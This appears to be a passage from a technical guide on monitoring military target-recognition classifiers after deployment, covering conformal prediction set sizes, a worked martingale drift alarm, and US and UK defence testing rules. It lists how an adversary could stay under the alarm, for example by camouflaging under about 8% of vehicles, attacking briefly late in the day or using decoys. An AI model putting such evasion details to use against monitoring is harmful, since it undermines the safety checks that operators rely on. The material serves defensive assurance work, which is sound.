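A red-team test can prove a weakness and measure its size, but it cannot put a confidence level on coverage against future tactics, because an enemy does not choose them at random from those the team tried. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, the buyer learns only that people with that skill and equipment needed more time.

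### Watching the size of the prediction sets

Once the device is in service, true labels may take weeks to arrive, so the first sign of trouble has to come from the device's own outputs. One candidate is the average size of the prediction sets. Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, tested this idea on EuroSAT, a civilian set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. They calibrated APS thresholds for four networks on 3,120 clean images and then added simulated sensor noise at five strengths. With a target error rate of 0.1 and Gaussian noise, the average number of labels per set was:

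| Network | No noise | Lightest noise | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 3.22 | 6.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

An alarm based on set size would work well for ResNet50 but hardly at all for InceptionV3 and DenseNet161, whose sets stayed small as the noise grew. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that a network whose uncertainty rises with noise is better for this kind of monitoring. They do not report coverage on the noisy images, so it is unclear how often the small sets left out the correct class. They also did not measure a false-alarm rate or test on satellite hardware.

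The MobileNetV2 result is the most relevant to small devices, but it is uncertain. At target error rates of 0.05 and 0.2, the published set sizes for MobileNetV2 are almost identical to those for InceptionV3, which may be a copying error. The two models' figures differ clearly only at 0.1, where MobileNetV2's average set grew by up to 87%.

Sets can also shrink when a network becomes confidently wrong, as they did in Lee's supply-chain tests. A monitor should therefore detect both increases and decreases in set size. The buyer can test the monitor by running images of disguised and unlisted vehicles through the device.

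### A worked alarm based on fair bets

A martingale test checks exchangeability by placing a series of bets that should make no money on average while conditions stay the same. If the winnings grow large, conditions have probably changed. The test works without labels if the bets are on a score that the device can calculate itself, such as the distance score.

Suppose the engineer has set the distance threshold so that 5% of ordinary vehicles exceed it. The monitor starts each day with a capital of 1 and updates it once per encounter:

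- If the vehicle exceeds the threshold, the capital is multiplied by 4.
- If it does not, the capital is multiplied by 0.842.

Under ordinary conditions, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100. Ville's inequality implies that a fair bet has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying its starting capital by 100. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm on at most one day in 100 on average, however many encounters there are each day.

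Four unusual vehicles in a row at the start of the day raise the capital to 256 and set off the alarm. If new camouflage makes 20% of vehicles exceed the threshold, the capital grows by about 15% per encounter and typically reaches 100 after about 33 encounters. The monitor must count each vehicle only once, because otherwise four frames of the same unusual vehicle would set off the alarm.

The 1% limit assumes that the 5% rate is correct. With 1,000 calibration images, the actual rate could be as high as about 6.5%, which would make the bet slightly profitable under ordinary conditions. Multipliers of 3.08 and 0.856 restore the limit for any rate up to 6.5%, but make the alarm slower.

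With the original multipliers, the alarm would miss several important changes:

- **Small changes.** The capital tends to shrink unless more than about 11% of vehicles exceed the threshold. If four in five camouflaged vehicles exceed it, an enemy can camouflage up to about 8% of vehicles without causing steady growth.
- **Short attacks late in the day.** After 20 ordinary encounters in a row, the capital is only 0.03, and the alarm needs six unusual vehicles in a row.
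- **Decoys with familiar features.** Their distance scores match those of real tanks, so the capital does not grow.
- **A new mix of listed vehicles.** Coverage can fall if rocket launchers replace tanks, even though every vehicle looks familiar.

An alarm also doesn't mean coverage has fallen. The first snow could set it off while the sets still contain the true label, and in Lee's tests the strength of such alarms was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. The sensible response is to stop relying on the promised coverage, label a random sample of recent images, and recalibrate if the sample confirms a loss.

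### What defence rules ask for

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test against a team that adapts addresses that requirement directly, unlike a coverage figure from ordinary images. The policy section gives no minimum coverage, sample size or confidence level. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the earlier wording was "ensure", a stricter requirement.

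The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone or ground sensor may fall outside it unless it is part of a weapon system. For weapons it covers, the armed services must monitor whether changes in design or operating environment require more testing. Some autonomous weapons also need new senior approval if their algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. A record of threshold changes and shift alarms would help officials decide when more testing or a new approval is needed.

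Military projects may not follow such rules in practice. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey was about a separate, non-binding 2021 memo on responsible AI that encourages monitoring, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

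The US rules are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and a review every year. It also ordered standard test methods for national security AI by 3 October, though some may remain classified. Both dates have passed, but no updated directive appears to be public, so a buyer should check which version applies. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

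The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it cannot show robustness by itself, and the supplier would need separate trials in unfamiliar conditions.

Two US Department of Defense documents deal with testing in more detail. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, including the problems that arise when operators have little or no part in a system's actions.

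The proposal by Darling and colleagues comes closer to requiring the evidence described here. It grades robustness on five levels, and the fourth requires a statistical guarantee, such as conformal coverage, checked across the whole range of operating conditions and backed by monitoring in service. However, it is a research proposal that no US buyer has to follow.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It sets general requirements for managing and assuring AI throughout a system's life. Buyers should check for later revisions. Whichever country's rules apply, the contract itself should state the required coverage, the confidence level, what counts as one case and which changes require a new test.
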